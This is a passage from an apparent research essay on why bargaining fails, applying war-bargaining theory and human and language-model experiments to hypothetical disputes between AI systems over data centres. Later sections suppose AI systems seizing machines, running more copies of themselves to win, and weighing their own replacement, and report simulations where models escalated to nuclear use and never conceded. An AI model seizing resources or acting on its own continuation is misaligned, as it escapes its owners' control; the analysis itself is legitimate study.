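These models seem to have been rigid in the relevant sense, because their prices did not change with what each side could get elsewhere. However, Shah and colleagues changed the alternatives and the time pressure together, and their results are about prices rather than the share of talks that failed. The models were also small and are now outdated.

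A model that ignores its fallback can look very agreeable. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) reports how often models reached agreement in negotiations between several parties, and how often an agreement gave a party less than its fallback. Some models ran both with and without a stage of reasoning before they answered:

| Model | Talks that ended in agreement | Agreements below a party's fallback | Sound agreements, as a share of all talks |
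|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0% | 41.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% | 36% |

The last column is based on the assumption that the third column gives percentages of agreements, which fits the figures if each row covers 200 negotiations. Without reasoning, both models reached more agreements but fewer sound ones, and the drop in sound agreements was much larger for GPT-5.4 Mini. A ranking by impasse rate would have favoured the version that gave away the most.

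AI systems that judge offers against their fallbacks can still fail to reach agreement. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), three copies of the model Qwen3-Next-80B each represented a group. One copy requested a plan, another chose one plan to put to a vote, and all three voted. If any voted no, every group received its fallback. In one game, the fallbacks were 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative asked for a plan that paid 51, 58 and 60, but the proposer offered one that paid 77, 33 and 71. This gave the second group less than its fallback, and its representative voted no, so the proposer got 41 points. Another available plan would have given the proposer 57 points and left the other two groups better off than their fallbacks.

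Only 6 of 60 games ended in a deal that benefited everyone. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. The voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the representative who stood to lose vetoed each of the other 83. Every veto was sensible given the offer, but each failed game was still an impasse because two of the four plans would have benefited all three groups. The proposer caused these impasses by repeatedly choosing plans that were bound to fail. Even with the extra information, it did no better than random choice, which would have picked a plan that helped everyone half the time.

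Removing the veto makes agreements easier to reach but not necessarily better. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, Ali compared majority voting with unanimity in games where the groups' interests conflicted. Under majority voting, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each left one group worse off than its fallback would have. Under unanimity, two offers passed, and both benefited everyone. A standoff resembles the unanimous version because a side that dislikes the terms can refuse them and fight.

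The Qwen experiment probably made voting easier than it would be in a real dispute. Each voter saw the offer compared with its own fallback, but apparently not the other groups' payoffs, so it had little reason to resent an unequal deal as the weaker human players seem to have done. But the proposer had only one chance, whereas a real negotiator could revise an offer after a refusal. A failed vote also did the proposer little harm, since it lost 16 points in the game described above. Ali did not test whether the proposer would choose more carefully if a veto started a fight.

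## Private information

The calculations so far assumed that each side knows how much the other would lose in a fight. In the dispute over the data centre, B might have backups of all its files, so that it would lose very little if its disks were wiped, and A might have no way of knowing this. A would then have to choose a demand without knowing the least that B would accept. Demand games leave out this problem because their players are uncertain only about each other's demands.

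### Why a rational side may risk a fight

Fearon analyses a simple case in which A makes a single demand and B either accepts it or fights. Suppose the prize is worth 1, A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting would do A damage worth 0.1. The damage to B is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 0.4, and only B knows how much it would be.

If A demands a share *x*, B keeps 1 − *x* by accepting. Fighting is worth 0.4 minus its cost to B, so B fights whenever that cost is below *x* − 0.6. For example, a demand of 0.70 leads to a fight if B's cost is below 0.10, which happens a quarter of the time. With that demand, A gets 0.70 three times out of four and 0.50, the value of a fight to A, the rest of the time.

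| A's demand | Chance that B fights | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0% | 0.600 |
| 0.70 | 25% | 0.650 |
| 0.75 | 37.5% | 0.656 |
| 0.80 | 50% | 0.650 |
| 0.90 | 75% | 0.600 |

A could guarantee peace by demanding 0.60, but it does best on average by demanding 0.75. B then fights with probability 0.375. Neither side has made a mistake, and both knew beforehand that a fight would leave less to share.

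The general result takes only a little more work. Let *a* be A's cost, let *C* be the highest cost B may have, and let *y* be the amount A demands above its chance of winning. Asking for slightly more pays off if B accepts, which has probability 1 − *y*/*C*. It also makes a fight slightly more likely, and a fight leaves A worse off by *y* + *a* than an accepted demand. The gain and the loss balance when 1 − *y*/*C* = (*y* + *a*)/*C*, so *y* = (*C* − *a*)/2. The probability of a fight is *y*/*C*, or

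(*C* − *a*)/2*C*.

This holds as long as *a* is smaller than *C* and the best demand is no more than the whole prize. If A's cost is at least *C*, A makes the safe demand and there is no fight.

Multiplying the prize and all the costs by 1,000 leaves the risk at 0.375, because the factor cancels. Enlarging only the prize doesn't change the risk either. With a prize of 10 and the original costs, A demands 6.15 instead of 6, and B still fights if its cost is below 0.15. But with the original prize, raising A's own cost from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers A's demand to 0.65 and the risk to 0.125.

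A higher cost for B can have the opposite effect. If B's cost could be anything up to 0.8, A would demand 0.95, and the risk would rise to about 0.44. Uncertainty about the cost matters more here than its average. If A knew that B's cost was between 0.15 and 0.25, A's best demand would still be 0.75, but B would always accept.

Fights in this model are also less destructive than B's average cost of fighting would imply. That average is 0.2, but B fights only when its cost is below 0.15, so its average cost in an actual fight is 0.075. Multiplying the rate of fighting by 0.2 would therefore overstate the damage to B.

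### Why talk may not help

Asking B how much it would lose in a fight would not help A. Suppose A demanded 0.65 from a B that claimed to be ready to fight and 0.80 from a B that admitted it was not. Every B would claim to be ready, so A would learn nothing from the claim and would go back to demanding 0.75. Fearon proves that announcements that B loses nothing by making change neither A's demand nor the overall risk of war, provided that A doesn't choose its demand at random.

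An honest warning can therefore fail because it sounds like a bluff. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders largely ignored such warnings. The German foreign secretary had written on 18 July that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Sides may also hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew more about its own recent military reforms. Fearon argues that the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of their forces. States also rarely reveal their war plans, because an opponent who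 knows them can prepare for them.

A signal is more convincing if a less determined side would be unwilling to send it. Mobilising troops can be convincing partly because it creates a real danger of war, so Fearon warns that costly signals can increase the risk of war. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) studies a costly signal that reassures instead of threatening. In its theoretical model, groups that would prefer peace may attack because they fear being attacked. A private message of reassurance makes conflicts less likely to start if its cost is moderate. If it costs too little, hostile groups imitate it, and if it costs too much, nobody sends it. If messages can leak, a failed attempt at reassurance can make later generations less trusting and prolong the conflict.

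Free talk is more useful when the two sides want similar things. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov cite earlier work in which it could almost eliminate an arms race, provided that very few players were determined to arm whatever happened. Two AI systems that both mainly fear being attacked might benefit in the same way, but systems competing for the same machines have much more reason to exaggerate.

### What no bargaining procedure can achieve

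The risk of 0.375 depends on A's power to make one final demand. If a mediator proposed 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, both could accept regardless of B's cost, because each would get its expected winnings without bearing the cost of a fight.

Sometimes no better procedure exists. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a theorem about a buyer and a seller of a single item. Each side knows only its own value for the item. The two values are independent, and each could lie anywhere in a continuous range that both sides know. The ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance whether a sale would benefit both. Both sides care only about their average gain. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, unless an outsider adds money or forces the two sides to take part. This is because each side gains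 by misstating its value.

The number of missed deals can be large. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the procedure that produces the greatest total gains allows a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. About 44 per cent of the sales that would have benefited both sides therefore don't happen. These are the least valuable sales, so the loss is only about 16 per cent of the possible gains.

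The theorem doesn't cover the example with A and B, because both of them know that some settlement is better than a fight. But hidden strength can produce a similar impossibility. Suppose B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.7, only B knows which, and each side loses 0.1 in a fight, whoever wins. If B is strong, it will accept no less than 0.6. A's chance of winning is 0.55 on average, so fighting is worth 0.45 to A.

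A procedure that always prevented a fight would have to give a weak B the same share as a strong one, because otherwise a weak B could gain by pretending to be strong. That share must be at least 0.6 for a strong B to accept it, which leaves A at most 0.4, less than it expects from fighting. If A knew B's strength, there would be a settlement range 0.2 wide whether B was weak or strong. So in this example, a fight can be ruled out only if A learns how strong B is.

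### People bargaining over a hidden sum

Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, measured how often pairs fail to agree when only one player knows how much money there is to share. Their 110 participants, at two Californian universities, played 120 rounds with changing partners. In each round the sum was equally likely to be $1, $2, $3, $4, $5 or $6, and only one player, the informed one, saw it. The pair had ten seconds to agree on what the uninformed player would get, using markers on a screen instead of words. If they failed, neither got anything.

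In theory, the risk of failure stops the informed player from always claiming that the sum is small. Suppose a player with $4 can give away $2 and be sure of a deal. If the player pretended to have only $3, they would give away $1.50 and keep $2.50. But if talks over $3 succeed only 80 per cent of the time, pretending is also worth $2 on average, so the player gains nothing by it. Failures therefore have to be more common when the sum is small.

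The theory doesn't determine the exact rates, so Camerer and colleagues worked out two versions. In one, players avoid waste where they can, even if that makes the split unequal. In the other, they always split the sum equally when they agree.

| Sum | Observed failures | Predicted, avoiding waste | Predicted, equal splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 58% | 60% | 71% |
| $2 | 52% | 40% | 57% |
| $3 | 46% | 20% | 43% |
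| $4 | 31% | 0% | 29% |
| $5 | 27% | 0% | 14% |
| $6 | 19% | 0% | 0% |

The failure rate averaged 39 per cent. It fell steadily as the sum rose, as the theory predicts. The equal-split version predicts failure rates closer to those observed, but when the sum was $5 or $6, the uninformed player most often got $2, as the other version predicts.

In the theory, the predicted failure rate for a sum depends on how it compares with the other sums that the uninformed player thinks possible. If all six sums were 100 times larger, the predicted rates would be the same, so the table is not evidence that larger stakes prevent failure.

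Hidden information probably doesn't explain all the failures. Neither version predicts any when the sum is $6, but 19 per cent of those rounds failed. That is within the range of 10 to 20 per cent that Camerer and colleagues report for earlier bargaining experiments in which theory predicted no failures. In many of those experiments, players insisted on different ideas of a fair split. The ten-second limit may also have contributed, since more than half of all deals came in the last two seconds. Repeating the experiment with both players able to see the sum would show how many pairs fail anyway.

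Hidden information also seems to cause fewer disagreements when people can talk freely. In the experiments that Camerer and colleagues review, pairs in which both sides had private information disagreed less often than theory predicts if they could meet or exchange messages. When each player could make only one offer, disagreements were more common and the theory's main predictions held well. Hidden information may also matter less in other games, since Quek found that it had no clear effect in an experiment on shifting power.

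### Language models bargaining with hidden values

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 language models could negotiate a price when the other side's limit was hidden. Its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, pairs each model with a computer program instead of another model. The program has a secret limit price, a degree of urgency and a bargaining stance, and it chooses its offers by fixed rules. GPT-5.2 puts the program's decisions into words but doesn't influence them. Each model took part in 1,800 negotiations, and in a third of them no price suited both sides. A model earned zero when it didn't reach an agreement.

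Twelve of the models almost always reached a deal when one was possible, with impasse rates from 0.1 to 4.9 per cent. They also almost never agreed when they should have refused. GPT-4o mini, the weakest model, had an impasse rate of 47.8 per cent.

Those failures were almost certainly mistakes. Zhang and colleagues ran the same negotiations with a simple rule that conceded 30 per cent of the remaining distance to its own limit with every offer. The rule had no more information about the other side than GPT-4o mini did, but it failed only 0.1 per cent of the time. GPT-4o mini wasn't trading a high risk of failure for better terms either, because when it did reach a deal, it got only 36 per cent of the available gain, compared with 52 to 72 per cent for the other models.

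Zhang and colleagues measured more directly how much of the money lost was due to hidden information and how much to mistakes. They gave each model the best estimate of the other side's type that the evidence allowed, then told it the true type, and compared its results with those of a near-optimal strategy. GPT-4o mini still did badly when told the true type, and poor use of information accounted for 98 per cent of its shortfall. Uncertainty that even perfect reasoning could not have removed accounted for 82 per cent of the shortfall for Grok 4.20 and 53 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

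The same method would work for impasses. An experimenter could run each negotiation twice, once with the values hidden and once with them visible to both sides. Mistakes, stubbornness or incompatible demands would explain any impasses in the second run, and the difference between the two impasse rates would be a fair estimate of the effect of hidden information.

The low impasse rates in TERMS-Bench probably wouldn't carry over to a standoff, even one between the same models. The program only moves towards its limit price, and the model loses nothing by delaying. The model can therefore try one price after another, whereas A had to risk everything on a single demand. Impasses were generally more common in Zhu and colleagues' business-school cases, where both sides had secrets, though poor bargaining seems to explain many of them. Training may also matter. In a 2017 experiment by Lewis and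 colleagues, a program that had learned to negotiate by trial and error failed to reach a deal with people more often than one that imitated human negotiators.

A closer test would give one model the role of A and another the role of B in the example above. If A always demanded 0.75 and B fought only when it expected to do better by fighting than by accepting, they would fail to agree 37.5 per cent of the time without either making a mistake. If A demanded 0.90, they would fail 75 per cent of the time, and half of those failures would happen because A asked for too much. The experimenter could also check each of B's refusals against B's cost of fighting.

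TERMS-Bench also found that all 13 models got worse terms when the program's messages reflected its real stance than when they revealed little. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led models to concede too much, while pressure made their behaviour brittle. If so, an opponent has even more reason to send misleading messages.

The ranking of models also held up well when Zhang and colleagues replaced the invented prices with ones based on real Amazon products, which made the settlement range roughly ten times narrower relative to the possible prices. Among 11 models, the rankings under the two sets of prices had a correlation of 0.90. This is encouraging for laboratory rankings, but the models were ranked by the share of the gain they won, not by impasse rate, and the opponent followed the same rules both times.

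### Inspecting code and disclosing conditionally

AI systems may eventually be able to prove things to each other that people can't. If a strong B could prove its strength, it would do so to get better terms. A would then take silence as a sign of weakness, so a weak B could no longer pass for a strong one. Economists call this **unraveling**, and it can remove the problem even if nobody forces B to disclose anything.

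Unraveling fails if proof takes a lot of resources, if A can't tell whether B can provide it, or if it reveals something that A could exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example of the last case. A country with a strong army has a weak point in one of two places. Its rival won't risk a sneak attack on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. Inspectors could confirm that the army is strong, but they would also find the weak point. The strong country therefore refuses the inspection, and if its rival thinks it is probably weak, they go to war.

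The proposed solution is conditional disclosure, in which each side submits a program that can read the other's program before deciding whether to reveal anything. The strong country's program could reveal its secrets only if the rival's program was guaranteed to offer an acceptable split and not exploit the weak point. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it, including outcomes without wasteful fighting. No side could then gain by switching to a different program.

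The proof shows that peace is possible but doesn't show that the parties will choose it. They still have to settle on one of the many acceptable splits, and two programs that each accept only a different split can clash, just as two binding demands can.

Disclosure can also become circular, since two programs that each wait for the other to disclose will wait forever. Di Giovanni and Clifton solve this with programs that simulate each other and, with a small probability, disclose without checking. A shared random signal makes both programs skip the check at the same point, which ends the chain of simulations. But a cheat can occasionally exploit the unconditional disclosure.

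The scheme requires each side to prove that the facts it discloses are true and that the code it has shown controls its behaviour. Each side must also be able to show its code without revealing its secrets. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of both systems in a secure box, where they can inspect each other and report only what their programs agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. They acknowledge that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough for this. A neural network's commitments may be hidden among its many parameters, and separately trained systems may be unable to read each other's commitments unless their developers cooperate.

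In the data-centre dispute, even if B's code were perfectly readable, it might show how much B cares about losing its files, but not whether its backups exist. To prove they exist, B would have to let A examine its storage, and A might then learn where the backups are and wipe them too. A secure box could in principle report only that B would lose very little in a fight. But A would also need proof that the storage records are genuine and that the copy of B in the box is the same system that controls the machines.

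## Repeated dealings and shifting power

Even if B could prove how strong it is today, both sides would still have to consider future disputes. A may be about to install a much better model, which may lead B to expect worse terms in every later dispute. A single demand game has no later disputes. Affonso's players met for ten rounds, but the rules gave them the same strength in every round.

### Two effects of a shared future

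The prospect of further dealings, which political scientists call the **shadow of the future**, can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose a truce is worth 3 machines a night to A, and A could gain 10 machines at once by breaking it, but doing so would end the truce for good. If there is a 50 per cent chance each night that the two sides will meet again, A would lose only 3 machines on average over all the later nights, so it gains by breaking the truce. At 90 per cent, A would lose 27 and does better to keep the truce. The gain and the loss are equal at about 77 per cent.

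Repeated dealings also help the sides predict each other's moves. In a demand game, a player who has seen the other claim 50 in each of nine rounds can be fairly sure about the tenth claim. But a player may hold out in the early rounds to teach the other to give way, so those rounds could produce more impasses than a one-off game would.

The shadow of the future can have the opposite effect when strength changes over time, especially if today's bargain affects who will be stronger tomorrow. For example, a company could use the machines it wins in one dispute to train a better model for the next. Winning is then worth more than the machines themselves, and more still if many disputes lie ahead. A side that expects to become weaker may therefore start a **preventive war**, fighting now to avoid bargaining from weakness later.

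### Why a declining side may refuse everything

Suppose one prize is at stake today and another tomorrow, each worth 1, and the winner of a fight today gets both. B would win a fight with probability 0.7 today but only 0.2 tomorrow, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Fighting today is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to B.

If B keeps the peace today, a fight over tomorrow's prize will be worth only 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.1 to it, so A will need to offer B only 0.1 tomorrow. Even if A gives B all of today's prize, B gets at most 1.1 in total, so it does better to fight today.

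The fight still wastes value. It is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A, so the two sides together expect 1.8 instead of 2. If B received 0.7 of the prize on both days, B would get 1.4 and A would get 0.6, and both would do better than by fighting. The fight is therefore an impasse, even though B is right to refuse every offer A can make today. A would promise B 0.7 of tomorrow's prize, but tomorrow A can offer 0.1 instead, and B can do no better than accept.

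This happens only if a second prize is likely enough. Let *w* be the probability that there is one to divide. Fighting today is worth 0.7(1 + *w*) − 0.1 to B, and peace is worth at most 1 + 0.1*w*, so B does better by fighting when *w* is greater than two thirds. With no second prize, B would accept any share above 0.6 and A would give it up to 0.8, so they could easily agree.

A smaller shift in power would also allow an agreement. If B's chance of winning fell to 0.5 instead of 0.2, A would have to offer it 0.4 tomorrow, and peace could be worth as much as 1.4 to B. Higher fighting costs help less than one might expect because they also reduce what A must offer tomorrow. If B's cost rose from 0.1 to 0.2, fighting today would be worth only 1.2 to B, but A could offer it nothing tomorrow, so B would still fight. B's cost would have to reach 0.4 for all of today's prize to be worth as much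 to it as fighting.

A could also pay B in advance. If A gave B all of today's prize plus slightly more than 0.2 from its own funds, B would prefer peace. A would still get about 0.7 overall, compared with 0.5 from fighting. Companies that can pay each other in cash may therefore avoid some preventive fights, provided the rising side has enough money before it becomes stronger.

### Longer futures in the laboratory

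Fearon's own version of the argument has no fixed last period. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be A's chance of winning in the first period and *p*<sub>2</sub> its higher chance in all later ones. Let *c* be B's cost of fighting, when the prize in each period is worth 1, and let *d* be the chance after each period that there will be another. B rejects every possible offer in the first period if

*d* × *p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*(1 − *d*)².

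A larger *d* makes this condition easier to meet, so a longer future makes a fight more likely. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested this prediction with 72 students. In each period, A offered B a share of the prize. If B rejected the offer, both paid 0.2, and a lottery gave one of them the whole prize in that period and every later one. A's chance of winning the lottery rose from 0.3 in the first period to 0.7 afterwards.

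With these numbers, the condition holds when *d* is above one half. Tingley set it at 0.7 for half of the students and at 0.3 for the rest. In theory, B should always fight in the first group, while in the second it should accept any offer of at least 73 per cent. Each student played against every other student in the session, and then they all did so again. They rejected first-period offers at these rates:

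| Offers | Longer future (*d* = 0.7) | Shorter future (*d* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 54% | 55% |
| All offers, second time through | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of 70 per cent or more, second time through | 61% | 35% |

Over the whole experiment, students rejected 58 per cent of offers with the longer future and 53 per cent with the shorter one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The effect appeared only once students had some experience, and even then it was much clearer for generous offers. With the shorter future, the average offer the second time through was only 63 per cent, below the minimum B should have accepted, so many of those fights happened because A had offered too little. Comparing only generous offers removes most of this problem, but the test is less clean because the students chose how much to offer.

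Tingley also had students in a class play the longer version either before or after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were about 9 per cent more likely to reject first offers, though the confidence interval ran from −5 to 25 per cent. There was no sign that learning about cooperation made them more peaceful.

*Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek, 2013) describes a related experiment by Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas, in which whoever won an early conflict received extra payoffs in later periods. Conflict became more common as further periods became more likely. Together, these results are moderately good evidence that a longer future can make people fight more when winning now brings lasting advantages.

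### Promises with and without enforcement

Quek's own experiment tested the broken promise directly. Seventy Harvard students bargained in changing pairs over 10 points. In the first stage, A proposed a division and B either agreed or fought. A fight at this stage split the points evenly and took 2 from each side, leaving each with 3. If B agreed, A became stronger and confirmed its demand in a second stage, where a fight would leave A with 5 points and B with 1.

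In half of the rounds the computer held A to its first demand, and in the others A could change it. Some students knew both sides' costs. Others knew only their own, and knew that the other side's was between 0 and 4. The pairs fought at these rates:

| Information | A held to its first demand | A free to change its demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both costs known | 17% | 63% |
| Only own cost known | 23% | 55% |

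Overall, the impasse rate was 20 per cent with enforcement and 59 per cent without it. In 93 per cent of the cases where B agreed in the first stage and A was free to change its demand, A offered less than it had promised. B usually expected this, since 89 per cent of the fights without enforcement took place in the first stage.

The conditions switched after five rounds. In the next round, the rate of fighting rose from 22 to 67 per cent among students who lost enforcement and fell from 63 to 25 per cent among those who gained it. Differences in temperament can't explain the result, because the same people behaved differently under the two rules.

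Private information made no significant difference, but it had little chance to in this experiment. When A could change its demand, theory predicted a fight whether or not the costs were known. When A could not, B did at least as well by accepting a 5–5 split as by fighting, at every possible cost. In Fearon's example with a hidden cost, by contrast, A risked a fight to get more from a weak opponent. Quek acknowledges that the result applies only to this form of private information. The result also doesn't show that hidden strength would be harmless in a standoff.

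### Smaller shifts, conversation and familiar opponents

Abbink and colleagues varied more of the conditions, with 470 students in Nanjing. In their game, A and B divided 10 tokens in each of two stages, and a fight in either stage decided who got all 20. At the baseline, B's chance of winning fell from 80 to 30 per cent between the stages, and a fight cost each side 5 tokens. Fighting at once was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to B, one more than A could give it in the first stage. If B's initial chance was 70 per cent instead, fighting was worth only 9 and A could offer enough to prevent it. B started a fight in the first stage at these rates:

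| Condition | Prediction | First-stage fights |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | fight | 56.6% |
| B's initial chance is 70 per cent | peace | 41.0% |
| A can bind itself to a second offer | peace | 44.3% |
| The players can exchange messages first | fight | 28.9% |
| The same two players meet in all 20 rounds | fight | 37.4% |
| A fight costs each side 9 tokens | peace | 26.8% |
| A fight costs each side 1 token | fight | 71.8% |

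A smaller shift in power and higher fighting costs made fights rarer, as predicted, but much less sharply than theory implies. A binding offer in the Nanjing experiment also helped much less than enforcement did in Quek's. A likely reason is that an even split was good enough for B in Quek's game, where fighting was worth 3 of the 10 points. In Nanjing, B could expect 11 of the 20 tokens from fighting, so A had to offer it more than half. In 42 per cent of cases A committed to giving B less than 11 tokens, and B then fought about 60 per cent of the time.

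Non-binding messages helped more than binding offers did. In every condition except the one with binding offers, A also announced a plan for its second offer but was free to change it. At the baseline, these announcements had no effect on whether B fought. But when the players could talk for two minutes first, B rejected a first offer of 5 tokens 31 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent at the baseline. Apparently, many pairs agreed on 5 tokens in each stage, and B trusted A to deliver the second 5.

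The lower rate among fixed pairs is consistent with Tingley's result. B returned to the stronger position at the start of each round, so it could punish a broken promise in the next one. Repetition therefore added a reason for restraint without making the loss of power last longer. In a standoff, by contrast, a side that has fallen behind may never regain its strength. Even among the fixed pairs, one fight made later fights more likely.

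The two-period example suggests that a growing prize would make preventive war more attractive. If tomorrow's prize were worth 2 instead of 1, fighting today would be worth 2.0 to B and peace at most 1.3. But in *War and Peace*, Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in a different game, where players chose whether to challenge a rival. Conflict was most common when economic prospects were declining and least common when they were improving. They attribute this to psychological costs and reciprocity, which the two-period example leaves out.

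### Japan in 1941

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely observe how leaders reason about a coming loss of power. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) examines Japan's decision to attack the United States, which is an exception because most records of the meetings where Japanese leaders made the decision have survived. In August 1941 the United States imposed a total oil embargo on Japan, whose armed forces depended on foreign oil.

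The supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War* compares the meetings before and after the embargo. In July, Japan's leaders accepted that war with the United States was possible but discussed no specific plan to attack it. In September, the navy's chief of staff warned that waiting was dangerous because oil and other vital supplies were shrinking daily. Briefing papers for the same meeting used the same reasoning as B in the two-period example, arguing that if Japan made concessions, a stronger United States would only demand more.

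The speed of the decline also mattered. The leaders feared that they would soon run out of oil, so they set a deadline for war, which left little time for diplomacy. In November the foreign minister told them that the lack of time made a settlement unlikely. Quek can't tell whether longer talks would have succeeded. Quek also chose the case partly because the shift in power was sudden and clear. The case therefore shows that leaders can reason this way, but not how often they do.

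### Language models in repeated games

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) put language models in a game with features of both the prisoner's dilemma and preventive war. All the players gain if they show restraint, but each can gain by attacking the others, and attacking first may be an advantage. The models went to war more often when the game had a finite number of periods. Having more than two players raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points.

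Both effects held within individual models, even though some models went to war far more often than others. This somewhat supports the earlier suggestion that the direction of an effect carries over more easily than a rate. Many wars began almost immediately. They came after an average of 0.5 peaceful periods in games with more than two players, and after 1.7 in games with a finite number of periods. Players can't learn much from repetition if they fight before they have seen how the others behave.

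The effect of a finite game fits the idea that restraint is more rewarding when two sides expect to keep dealing with each other. But we cannot infer from it whether a longer future would make a model that is losing strength more likely to attack. To test that, an experimenter would have to vary both how much one side's strength will change and how long the game may last.

The choices Affonso published could at least show whether two models' bargaining claims become more compatible over ten rounds. In the traffic study, Gemma's agents rarely settled after the first round, which is not encouraging, but those rounds were all part of one negotiation. Separate disputes would give a model more chance to learn from a failure if it could remember the earlier ones. Without a record of those disputes, it would also have no reputation to protect.

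The Nanjing game would be easy to run with language models. If a pair of models fought equally often when B's initial chance was 80 per cent and when it was 70 per cent, they would probably be ignoring the shift in power. If they always fought in the first case and never in the second, they would be following the theory much more closely than people do. The experimenter could then enforce A's promises and see how far the rate of fighting fell. Any remaining fights would need another explanation, such as offers that were too low.

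### Could AI systems keep their promises?

Promises between AI systems would be harder to rely on if one side's capabilities grew much faster than the other's. A state usually needs years to build up an army, but an AI system might become much stronger overnight when its owner installs a new model. If B learns on Monday that A's new model will arrive on Friday, B has four days to reach a deal or attack. AI systems can exchange offers far faster than diplomats can, so a short deadline may matter less to them, unless people have to approve the deal. If both sides expect similar upgrades, their relative strength may hardly change.

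Copying could turn a small advantage into a large one, because a system that wins more machines can run more copies of itself. Copying could also make it harder to know who has broken a promise. B's threat to end a truce restrains A only if B will recognise A later, and A might break the deal through a copy under another name. But copies with the same weights and instructions probably behave alike, so B could learn something about all of them by watching a few.

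If a system is replaced, the new version may not behave like the one that made the promise. This matters less if the owner also made the promise and a court can hold the owner to it. A system that expects its owner to replace it, and that cares only about its own results, has less reason to keep a truce because its future is shorter, but it also has less reason to start a preventive war. In the two-period example, B would no longer want to fight if it thought it had less than a two-thirds chance of still being there for the second prize. But a system that acts for its owner should care about the owner's future, which continues after an upgrade.

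Enforceable code could make promises much easier to trust. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) designed a game in which each agent proposes an action, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit. If every agent commits, the environment carries out the proposals. Otherwise, each agent acts freely. They prove that this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents that learned by trial and error also earned more with this method than with several alternatives, though these agents were not language models.

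However, each commitment in that game covers only the current step. It would hold A to today's offer but not to tomorrow's, which is the one B worries about. Code that covered later steps would also have to remain binding after the shift in power. If A controls the computer that runs the agreement, or could seize it once it is stronger, A can rewrite the code when the time comes to honor the agreement.

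An outside party that A could not overpower could solve this problem. In the two-period example, A could give B all of today's prize and place 0.4 of tomorrow's with a trustee, who would release it to B if B had kept the peace. B would then get 1.4 and A 0.6, which is better for both than fighting. Two companies disputing a data centre could do this by giving a cloud provider control of the access keys to some of the machines. This would be much harder for two armies disputing an airfield, because nobody may be able to stop the stronger one from coming back to take it.

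## Simulated crises between language models

In a simulated crisis, experimenters assign each of two language models an army described in a prompt and ask what it would do in a dispute, for example over an airfield. These simulations fall between a demand game and a real standoff. They add threats, force, a history of earlier moves and a vivid account of what a war would destroy to the demand game, but nobody loses anything real if war breaks out.

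### Nuclear crises without concessions

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Nine games had only a 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. As in a demand game, neither side saw the other's choice before making its own. The models chose from 30 actions, ranked from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. They saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers Payne used to rank them. Whichever side chose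 the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. The software also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The next table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation:

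| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 ended up in all-out war twice, both times by accident, when it chose a lesser nuclear action that the software then escalated to all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it was told that the enemy was about to strike and that the side that struck first would probably survive.

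Eight of the 30 steps were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender, and no model chose one. The most accommodating action they took was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times (6.9 per cent of all choices). Payne suggests that training may make it hard for models to capitulate, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

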